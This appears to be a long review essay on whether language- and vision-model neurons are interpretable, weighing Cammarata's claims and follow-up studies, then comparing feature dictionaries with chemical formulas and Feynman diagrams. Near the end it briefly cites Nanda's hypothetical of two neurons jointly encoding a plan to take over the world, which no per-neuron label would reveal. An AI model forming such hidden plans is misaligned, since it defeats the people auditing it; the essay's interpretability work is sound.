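Researchers train dictionaries, transcoders and NLAs largely because they believe that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for this belief. Cammarata had helped to spread the belief himself. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that tried to describe neurons automatically and failed on almost all of them. His working hypothesis is now that neurons are readable as they are, so researchers can study a network without first training a second model to untangle it.

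### The cat and car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Cammarata describing how he returned to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and wondered for the first time what they might all have in common. His answer was a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and flames, and round shapes inhibit it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the list of things it responds to.

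*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, explains how the older pictures could have misled people. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that an optimised image tends to pick up whiskers and fur, even if the neuron responds to a shape. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the optimisation stayed close to the activations real images produce. The team also looked at what inhibits a neuron most, which earlier researchers had mostly ignored.

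Any two objects share some property, so a label that covers both cats and cars is weak evidence by itself. The flames and the pool table are better evidence, because nobody would have predicted them from the old label. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also does not respond to a dobermann's face, which fits a detector of pointed shapes better than a detector of animals. A stricter test, modelled on the one for curve detectors, would use artificial V shapes drawn at many angles. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a more modest claim, since a plain V detector would respond equally to a V on any object.

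*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to feed a group of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car as a pattern across the dog neurons that later neurons would decode. It was their only example of superposition in a circuit. Cammarata now says that no later neuron decodes the pattern. He says his team traced gradients through the circuit, cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. They looked like dog neurons because the training set has far more dogs than cars. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that dogs, cars and other objects can share.

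### Neurons that branch out

Some neurons still respond to things with no obvious common property. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that, as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last items look unrelated because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

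Under superposition, a network could have grouped unrelated things in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn almost nothing from the grouping it uses. Under recursive generalization, the grouping shows what the network treats as similar. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture in a neuron that responded to "pr", scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, and some Bengali. But the strings were base64, and when he decoded them he found words with "pr". He found the same thing when he translated the Bengali.

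A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so a researcher who sees only the finished neuron can always invent a path from "iy" to "do it yourself". The path becomes evidence if its steps appear in that order during training. Cammarata says he can now watch neurons grow, which he couldn't do in 2021, when a paper he worked on first suggested the idea. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them spread into what he calls reasonable, adjacent territory. "Adjacent" is still his own judgement, which blind raters could test by comparing real chains with false ones assembled from the stages of different neurons.

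A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* similarly suggests that a network may use a single concept that people don't recognise. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics, for example, might see no pattern in the inputs that activate a direction tracking entropy. This is plausible, but it means that no list of odd examples could refute the claim that a neuron has one meaning. To make the claim testable, researchers need to describe that meaning precisely enough for examples to contradict it.

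### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this mostly to the architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse than it was. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

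He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is not what we would expect if networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of neurons, because the smallest versions would then be the most muddled. The pattern resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, except that the splitting happens in the network itself.

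The experiment deserves more weight than the new label for one old neuron, because Cammarata changed the supposed cause of superposition and looked for the effect. He also tested the last layer, which was the hardest part of the original network to interpret. But "easily interpretable" is again his own rating, though anyone can browse the retrained network and disagree. The network is also an image classifier, which has a much narrower task than a language model.

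### Three percentages

The essay's figures for language models attracted the most attention, and people often compared them as if they measured the same thing.

| Share | Network and sample | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | An automated description passes the project's most generous measure |
| About 70% | A random 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning |
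| About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | The pole has one main job, often with small offshoots |

The 2023 figure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and a language model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*), so a low score could mean a neuron with no clear meaning or a bad description. At least some descriptions were bad. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did, and scores improved when it had to think of counterexamples and revise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions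 GPT-4 was most confident in and found that even these had high error rates.

The first two rows of the table concern the same network, so only the tools and the standard for success changed between them. Chance can't explain the difference, because the sampling error for a figure of 70% in a random sample of 500 is typically no more than four points either way. But we can't tell from the two figures how much of the rise came from better descriptions and how much from the different standard. Mowshowitz likewise warns that the field's 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

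The third row changes the network and also the thing being counted. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes

activation = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

where **x** is the MLP's input, **g** and **u** are two learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the second factor. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and judges each separately. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those may have two different jobs, one per pole. Of the other poles in Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

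The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strong activations concern the Titanic and whose weak ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose it reaches 10 on the Titanic, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. It has one topic if researchers count only activations above half the maximum, but three if they count everything above a tenth. Using percentiles changes the result again, because if a neuron is strongly active on only one token in 10,000, most of the tokens in its top 1% activate it weakly. In small samples where Cammarata considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

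Whether a neuron does one thing also depends on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be counted as one job or two. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes nearly the opposite choice from Cammarata's, treating many neurons as polysemantic and arguing that forcing a single description on them yields vague generalizations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

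Cammarata agrees that the precise number, 90%, isn't important. He says he included one because early readers felt lost without it, and that he cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but it means the 90% can't also serve as the evidence that neurons are clean. A vague label is easy to fit to a neuron but predicts little, so a better measure is how well the labels predict what neurons do.

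### Predicting a neuron from its description

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire tried to measure this in a companion paper the following month. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

They first tested whether researchers can safely ignore weak activations. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This is a better reason than convenience to focus on strong activations, as Cammarata did. The result is an average, though, so a weak activation could still matter a great deal in a rare situation.

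Tigges and colleagues then redefined what it means for a neuron to have one job. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", so two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others, and neurons with several modes had only a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

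Counting modes is better than asking whether a set of passages looks coherent, because it depends on measured effects in the network. But researchers still have to decide how similar two sets of causes and effects must be to count as one mode, so the problem of defining "one thing" remains in a more technical form. Tigges and colleagues rightly include random directions as baselines. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions as often as in their "neurons", and if random mixtures of neurons had as few modes as single neurons, having few modes would not be a reason to prefer neurons.

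Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
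- **Synthesis.** From the descriptions, the researchers could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these. Random text seldom mentions ships, so the description "ships" would do well for the Titanic neuron even though it is too broad. Passages about other ships would make a harder test. Simulation is more demanding, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token, and those predictions have to work in place of the real activations inside the model. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute would undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means the simulation undid about 0.006. Synthesis shows that a description applies beyond the examples it was based on. But text that activates a neuron more than any real passage may exaggerate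 what the neuron normally detects, as optimised images can for vision neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are a good unit, researchers should be able to build small circuits from them. Earlier comparisons suggested that neuron circuits were far larger than circuits of SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these comparisons had mistakenly measured the MLP's outputs, whose coordinates are axes of the residual stream. They instead measured the neurons' activations before the MLP's last weight matrix mixes them, because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. Switching from outputs to activations was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller.

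The test used sentences such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by its effect on the difference between the two words' scores, using 300 pairs of sentences. They kept the k highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. A circuit is faithful if it works when the researchers set everything outside it to its average, and complete if the behaviour disappears when they set the circuit itself to its average:

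Faithfulness = (m(circuit kept) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

where m is the average difference in scores. If the full model prefers "are" by 4, the circuit alone by 3.8, and a model with everything at its average by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed instead of kept, and should be close to 0.

Arora and colleagues first scored the neurons with integrated gradients, a common method that averages gradients at several points between two sentences. SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a single gradient from a simplified copy of the model. In this copy, attention scores and some other factors stay frozen, much as in an attribution graph. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly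 perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers measured both on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified copy being accurate.

They also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons. Lindsey and colleagues had to train a transcoder with millions of latents to find these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit of neurons requires no such training and has no reconstruction error.

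The study shows that researchers need as few neurons as SAE latents for this purpose, but they could find 200 neurons that control a verb's form and still be unable to describe any of them. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and researchers know in advance which pairs of sentences to compare.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to testing readability by examining what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They use the J-lens to translate the neuron's output direction into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output does the same thing in both cases. The automated description of its inputs never mentions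 John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The words "at once" make this standard easier to meet than having one meaning, because a neuron that contributed different concepts in different contexts would still meet it. Still, a neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction every time it is active, so reading that direction is a sensible way to find what its activations have in common. In Part 2 of the same study, neurons the researchers chose without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. SAE latents have the same weakness relative to trained classifiers. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

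### How many neurons a prediction needs

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. All four families of dense models, which use every MLP on every token, followed this pattern.

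| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models also predict text better, so 2.9% of their loss is a smaller amount, which makes the test slightly stricter for them. This could explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of twenty.

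inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but has invited Goodfire to respond and promised a separate test of the 90% claim.

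The need for 286,000 neurons is compatible with the circuits of about 200 because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to their averages and looked at one choice between two words. For the larger count, inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and looked at the model's full prediction for the next token. So a researcher with a specific question may need to read only a few hundred neurons, while a full account of even one token would take hundreds of thousands of labels.

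Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that their account is complete. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, so researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

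Cammarata offers a partial answer. He expects understanding to compound, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. Mapping the whole network may then be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception. Researchers can also notice combinations by tracing causes and effects, as Tigges and colleagues did. But explained neurons help explain their neighbours only when most of the explanations are right, and the approach guarantees nothing about combinations that never occurred while researchers were watching. Cammarata calls it highly speculative that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

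The choice of text affects all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. People most need explanations in these cases, which are rare in ordinary web text. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, tell researchers more about what a model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. A neuron with one job on ordinary text could have a second that appears only on unusual text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists from different sources would suggest.

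### Readable neurons and superposition

Cammarata presents his findings as evidence for neurons and against superposition, but either claim could be true without the other. A polysemantic neuron never proved superposition, so showing that the cat and car neuron detects a V only removes an illustration of it. The reinterpretation of the dog circuit matters more, because that circuit was supposed to show a network storing a feature in superposition and reading it back. But losing one such circuit doesn't show that there are no others. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained still store more features than they have dimensions, so superposition is possible. Cammarata's results from networks of different sizes suggest that image classifiers respond to a shortage of neurons in another way.

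Readable neurons also do not rule out further features in the directions between them. Someone could correctly describe every curve neuron in InceptionV1 and still miss the curve orientations that Gorton found only in combinations of neurons.

In language models, having many readable neurons makes overlap harder to avoid. Every MLP neuron writes its output to the residual stream. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons matter on a single token, but the stream has only a few thousand dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles. Many of these neurons may write nearly the same thing. But to the extent that they have distinct meanings, as Cammarata argues, the stream must hold far more features than it has dimensions. This is superposition, and researchers use most published dictionaries to look for it in the residual stream.

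## Chemical formulas compared with feature dictionaries

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or latents are the better units for describing a network, but they use both. Similarly, nineteenth-century chemists wrote compounds as combinations of elements for decades before they agreed on atomic weights, and longer still before they agreed that atoms existed.

### Letters for elements

Chemistry had symbols long before it had formulas. Alchemists used signs that linked metals to planets, and Antoine Lavoisier's allies designed a more systematic set of symbols in the late eighteenth century. In 1808, John Dalton proposed that the atoms of each element have a characteristic weight. He drew atoms as marked circles and positioned them to show how he thought they were arranged in a compound.

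The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, in *Essay on the Cause of Chemical Proportions* (1813–14), complained that the older chemical symbols took longer to write than an abbreviated word and had to be larger than ordinary type. He replaced them with the first letter of each element's Latin name, adding a second letter where two elements would otherwise share a symbol, as with S for sulphur and Si for silicon.

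Each letter also stood for a fixed quantity. Berzelius called it one volume, because gases combine in simple ratios by volume. He wrote sulphuric acid as S + 3O (chemists then left out the water) and gave a table of weights in which oxygen is 100 and sulphur 201. The formula therefore means 201 parts by weight of sulphur to 300 of oxygen, or 40% sulphur. The table also showed how far experiments disagreed, with values for sulphur from 200 to 210.

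The letters caught on slowly. Mike Sutton reports in *Chemistry World* that Dalton hated them and that Berzelius made little use of them for some years. Berzelius also kept changing the details, at one point marking oxygen with dots. At first he was unsure whether formulas would work for organic compounds, where they turned out to matter most.

### Klein's paper tools

In *Paper Tools*, the historian Ursula Klein (2019) argues that chemists used formulas much as they used laboratory equipment. People can see and rearrange symbols on paper, so the symbols help them think as well as record their thoughts. Each letter in a formula stands for exactly one unit, so the formula is a simple model of a compound made of building blocks, even though the letter S doesn't look like sulphur. Klein compares formulas with ancient Egyptian numerals, in which a row of strokes both names a number and contains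 that many strokes.

To model a reaction, chemists wrote down the letters of the starting substances and tried to rearrange them into the products they had found. In Klein's account, this work on paper could raise questions that nobody had set out to answer. Her example is the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who studied how chlorine turns alcohol into a liquid called chloral. In modern symbols, the reaction is

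C₂H₆O + 4Cl₂ → C₂HCl₃O + 5HCl

Chemical analysis shows only that the alcohol lost five hydrogens and gained three chlorines. Working with formulas on paper, Dumas could treat two of the hydrogens as removed without replacement and the other three as replaced one for one by chlorine. This raised the question of whether chlorine can take hydrogen's place in a compound, which the totals alone do not suggest.

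It is hard to prove that chemists needed the letters to find this pattern. A patient chemist could have found it by dividing the weights, and there is no comparison group of chemists who worked without formulas. But the letters made the task much easier, as the next reaction Dumas studied shows.

### Three chlorines for three hydrogens

Dumas exposed acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, to chlorine in sunlight and obtained a new acid, now called trichloroacetic acid:

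C₂H₄O₂ + 3Cl₂ → C₂HCl₃O₂ + 3HCl

| | Carbon | Hydrogen | Chlorine | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid, share of weight | 40.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 53.3% |
| Trichloroacetic acid, share of weight | 14.7% | 0.6% | 65.1% | 19.6% |
| Acetic acid, units in formula | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trichloroacetic acid, units in formula | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every percentage changes. In the formulas, carbon and oxygen stay the same, and three chlorines replace three hydrogens. The two descriptions are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, because anyone with a table of atomic weights can convert between them, but a reader can see the substitution only in the formulas.

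The result was awkward for Berzelius, who believed that electrical attraction holds compounds together. He wrote copper sulphate as CuO + SO₃, with the plus sign between a positive part and a negative one. On this theory, hydrogen is positive and chlorine negative, so swapping one for the other should upset the compound's balance. But Sutton explains that in many compounds chlorine replaced hydrogen without making the molecule unstable or changing its chemical character much.

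Berzelius replied that the two acids were very different, since they had different densities, boiling points and smells. Dumas, in *Note on the Constitution of Acetic and Chloroacetic Acids* (1839), answered that he had meant their fundamental chemical properties, and supported this with a prediction. Alkali splits the chlorinated acid into carbon dioxide and chloroform, CHCl₃. If acetic acid belongs to the same type, it should split in the same way, with hydrogen in place of chlorine:

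C₂HCl₃O₂ → CO₂ + CHCl₃

C₂H₄O₂ → CO₂ + CH₄

Dumas gently heated a salt of acetic acid with a strong base, collected the gas and exploded it with oxygen. In one run, 32 volumes of gas used 64 volumes of oxygen and produced 32 of carbon dioxide, exactly as expected for CH₄. The gas was marsh gas, now called methane, which he says chemists had never known how to make. He says he had predicted this only "after a fashion", but a different gas would still have been evidence against him.

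According to Gerard (2002), Dumas's theory of types led chemists to reject Berzelius's electrical theory, although Auguste Laurent had developed some of the ideas earlier. Berzelius's notation had thus helped to overturn his own theory of compounds. In the twentieth century, electron theory brought electrical forces back into the explanation of chemical bonds, so Berzelius was partly right.

### Formulas without agreed weights

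The formulas above are modern. Dumas wrote acetic acid as C₈H₈O₄ because he gave carbon half its modern weight and described twice as much of the acid. In his notation, six chlorines replace six hydrogens, but the substitution is just as clear, and the prediction about marsh gas (his C₄H₈) works equally well.

Chemists could disagree like this because weighing doesn't settle a formula. Water contains eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. An oxygen atom therefore weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Dalton chose HO because he assumed the simplest combination was the most stable. Chalmers, in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, points out that the choice of formula arises even for someone who doesn't believe in atoms, who can read H₂O as two standard portions of hydrogen with one of oxygen,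 whatever the portions are made of.

Many chemists read formulas this way. Berzelius thought the atomic theory was full of difficulties and preferred to speak of volumes. Dumas became a "virulent anti-atomist", in Gerard's words, after finding anomalies in vapour densities. The reality of atoms remained controversial until the beginning of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry*.

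Chalmers goes further and argues that formulas, not Dalton's atoms, made progress possible. In Dalton's books, the atomic constitution of a compound comes after the chemistry is finished and doesn't guide any new experiment. This seems right about Dalton, but chemists may not have been able to use formulas so freely if the idea of indivisible units hadn't made whole numbers seem natural, even to those who doubted that the units were atoms.

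### Cannizzaro's case at Karlsruhe

By 1860, the rival conventions had become a nuisance, especially in teaching. About 140 chemists met in Karlsruhe that September to discuss what "atom", "molecule" and "equivalent" should mean and how to write formulas. Wurtz, one of the organisers, describes the main choice in *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe* (1929), published long after his death. In one notation, a formula stood for a molecule, so water was H₂O and ammonia H₃N. In the other, it stood for an equivalent, the amount that combines with or replaces a fixed amount of another substance, and water was HO.

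August Kekulé told the commission preparing the congress's questions that either system would work as long as nobody mixed the two, which people often did. If someone writes water as HO, with a weight of 9, and ammonia as H₃N, with a weight of 17, the first formula represents half a molecule and the second a whole one.

The Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro argued that there was a reason to choose. He relied on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If so, the densities of two gases give the relative weights of their molecules. A chemist can then work out how much oxygen each molecule contains. In modern figures, on a scale where a hydrogen molecule weighs 2:

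| Gas | Weight of a molecule | Share of oxygen | Weight of oxygen in a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour | 18 | 88.9% | 16 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 57.1% | 16 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 72.7% | 32 |
| Oxygen | 32 | 100% | 32 |

The smallest amount of oxygen is 16, and the others are multiples of it, so 16 is the natural choice for its atomic weight. The remaining 2 in water is hydrogen, whose atomic weight is 1 by the same reasoning, so the formula is H₂O. If oxygen's atomic weight were 8, every molecule containing oxygen would have an even number of oxygen atoms, and that pattern would need an explanation.

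Kekulé wanted chemical reactions to define the molecule, with physical measurements only as a check. Wurtz remarked that no chemical fact yet supported the idea that an oxygen molecule contains two atoms. The congress had no power to bind anyone, and its debates on definitions ended without a resolution. Most chemists had ignored the 1858 pamphlet in which Cannizzaro set out his method, according to the Science History Institute's *Setting the Table*. At the end of the congress, Cannizzaro's colleague Angelo Pavesi handed out copies of Cannizzaro's lectures, and chemists came to accept his atomic weights over the following years. A second kind of measurement, gas density, changed their minds by giving consistent answers across many compounds.

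### The periodic table

The historian Michael Gordin extends Klein's idea to the periodic table in *Paper Tools and Periodic Tables* (2018). Dmitri Mendeleev, who had attended the Karlsruhe congress, was writing a textbook. Physics World reports that his first volume had covered only eight of the 63 known elements, and he needed a compact way to present the rest. In 1869 he arranged the elements by atomic weight so that similar ones lined up. The arrangement depended on the new weights. With the older values of 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen, lithium, at 7, would have fallen between them.

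Mendeleev left gaps where no known element fitted and used the neighbouring elements to predict what belonged there. For the gap below silicon he expected an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5. Germanium, which Clemens Winkler discovered in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. But Mendeleev also used the table to place the ether, the substance physicists then thought carried light, and no such element exists. Gordin argues that whether chemists accepted such proposals depended partly on how the proposer presented the balance between data and manipulation on paper.

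### What carries over to dictionaries

Klein and Gordin write about chemistry. In *Paper tools*, Crease (2019) connects their work with studies of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. None of the three discusses neural networks. Williams and colleagues do, but they draw their comparisons from the life sciences. So none of these writers makes the comparison between formulas and dictionaries that follows, and their historical evidence doesn't support it directly.

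A chemical formula describes a compound as a combination of units from a fixed list, and a feature dictionary does the same for an activation. Both leave out how the units are connected. Acetic acid and methyl formate are different substances with the same formula, C₂H₄O₂, and a list of active latents doesn't show which latents influenced which others. Chemists later drew structural formulas to show the links between atoms, and researchers now use attribution graphs for roughly the same purpose.

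Chemical substitution also has a parallel in neural networks. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku still named a state capital, but a different one. Dumas's acid likewise kept its type when chlorine replaced hydrogen. In each case, the experimenters could say what changed and what stayed the same only because they had a list of parts.

Chemists used formulas productively for nearly fifty years before they agreed on atomic weights, so feature dictionaries can be useful without a canonical set of features. But the chemists' disagreement was narrower. Anyone could convert HO into H₂O by doubling oxygen's weight and the number of hydrogen atoms. No such rule converts one dictionary into another, because many latents in one have no counterpart in the other.

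Chemists also had a working test for a unit. Lavoisier had defined an element as a substance that nobody can break down by chemical means. The test was fallible, and Berzelius mistook nitrogen for an oxide. His first table therefore lists a "nitric radicle" instead of nitrogen and gives ammonia as 6H + N + O. His weights make ammonia 18% hydrogen, which is about right, because what he wrote as N + O was all nitrogen. He got good totals from the wrong units, much as an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly with a false "French question" latent. But chemists could try to extract the oxygen, and when nobody succeeded, they came to treat nitrogen as an element. Leask and colleagues' second dictionary broke latents into smaller parts, but it couldn't show whether the network uses those parts.

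Interpretability also has rival conventions, including dictionaries of different sizes. Williams and colleagues say that researchers have no principled way to choose among these dictionaries, and suggest that the best choice may depend on what they want to explain. The history of chemistry partly supports this view, because equivalents worked well enough for reporting an analysis. But it also shows that a question can stay unresolved for a long time and still have an answer. Kekulé could reasonably call the choice of notation a matter of consistency, yet gas densities favoured H₂O regardless of what a chemist wanted to use the formula for.

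### Weights and failed predictions

Chemical formulas and feature dictionaries differ most in how easily mistakes can be found. The formula S + 3O implies that sulphuric acid is 40% sulphur, and any laboratory with a good balance could check this without using Berzelius's notation or sharing his theory. The weight he assigned to sulphur also had to fit every other sulphur compound, with whole numbers of atoms in each formula. An SAE can use any positive amount of a latent, so it has far more freedom to fit an activation with the wrong units.

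Researchers can repeat a measurement of reconstruction error too, but they train the dictionary to reduce that error and accept much of the error that remains. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variance unexplained, and nobody took that as a reason to reject any particular latent. Unexplained variance is not the same as missing weight, but a chemist who couldn't account for a third of a sample's weight would have looked for a missing element.

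A chemist's own measurements of weight could also lead him to accept compounds that his theory ruled out. Berzelius's electrical theory implied that compounds should contain one atom of one element with one or more of another, but analyses repeatedly gave ratios such as two to three. Sutton reports that Berzelius eventually accepted these compounds, though he regarded them as anomalies.

Predictions based on a latent's label can also fail, as when a latent labelled "starts with S" didn't activate on the word "short". But researchers can't tell from the failure whether to change the label, the latent or the sparsity penalty. A chemist in another city could check a formula by weighing the sulphur, whereas another laboratory can't easily settle this question with its own dictionary, because that dictionary may not contain the latent.

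## Feynman diagrams compared with path expansions of a transformer

A Feynman diagram stands for one term in a long sum that physicists calculate to predict how particles behave. Interpretability researchers can also write the output of a simplified transformer as a sum, with one term for each path through its attention heads. Both notations help people keep track of more terms than they could otherwise manage. Physicists usually have a good reason to ignore the complicated terms, but interpretability researchers generally lack one.

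### Lost terms in quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how light interacts with electrons and other charged particles. In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, which are short-lived particles of light that no detector records. The electrons can exchange one or more photons, and a physicist has to add up the contributions of all the possibilities.

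In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, the historian David Kaiser (2005) writes that after the Second World War, the equations of quantum electrodynamics still gave infinite answers beyond the simplest approximation, and the algebra was very hard to keep straight. In the mid-1930s, a student of Werner Heisenberg had tried to calculate just the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. It was easy to confuse two terms or leave one out.

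Richard Feynman presented his diagrams to 28 theorists at a meeting in Pennsylvania in 1948. He first used them to write down every term, then removed the infinities one term at a time with a set of techniques called renormalization.

### One diagram, one term

Suppose one electron starts at point 1 and another at point 2, where each point is a position in space and time. The second electron travels to point 6, emits a virtual photon and recoils towards point 4. The photon travels to point 5, where the first electron absorbs it and veers off towards point 3. Feynman drew the electrons as straight lines and the photon as a wavy line between them. Each part of the drawing has a matching factor:

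| Part of the drawing | Factor |
|---|---|
| Electron line from point a to point b | K(b, a) |
| Photon line between points 5 and 6 | S(5, 6) |
| Vertex, where a photon line meets an electron line | e, the electron's charge |

Leaving out constants and the matrices that keep track of the electrons' spin, the whole drawing stands for

e² Σ K(3, 5) K(4, 6) S(5, 6) K(5, 1) K(6, 2)

where the sum (strictly, an integral) runs over all possible positions of points 5 and 6. The result is a complex number called an amplitude. Physicists add the amplitudes of all the diagrams and square the size of the total to get a probability.

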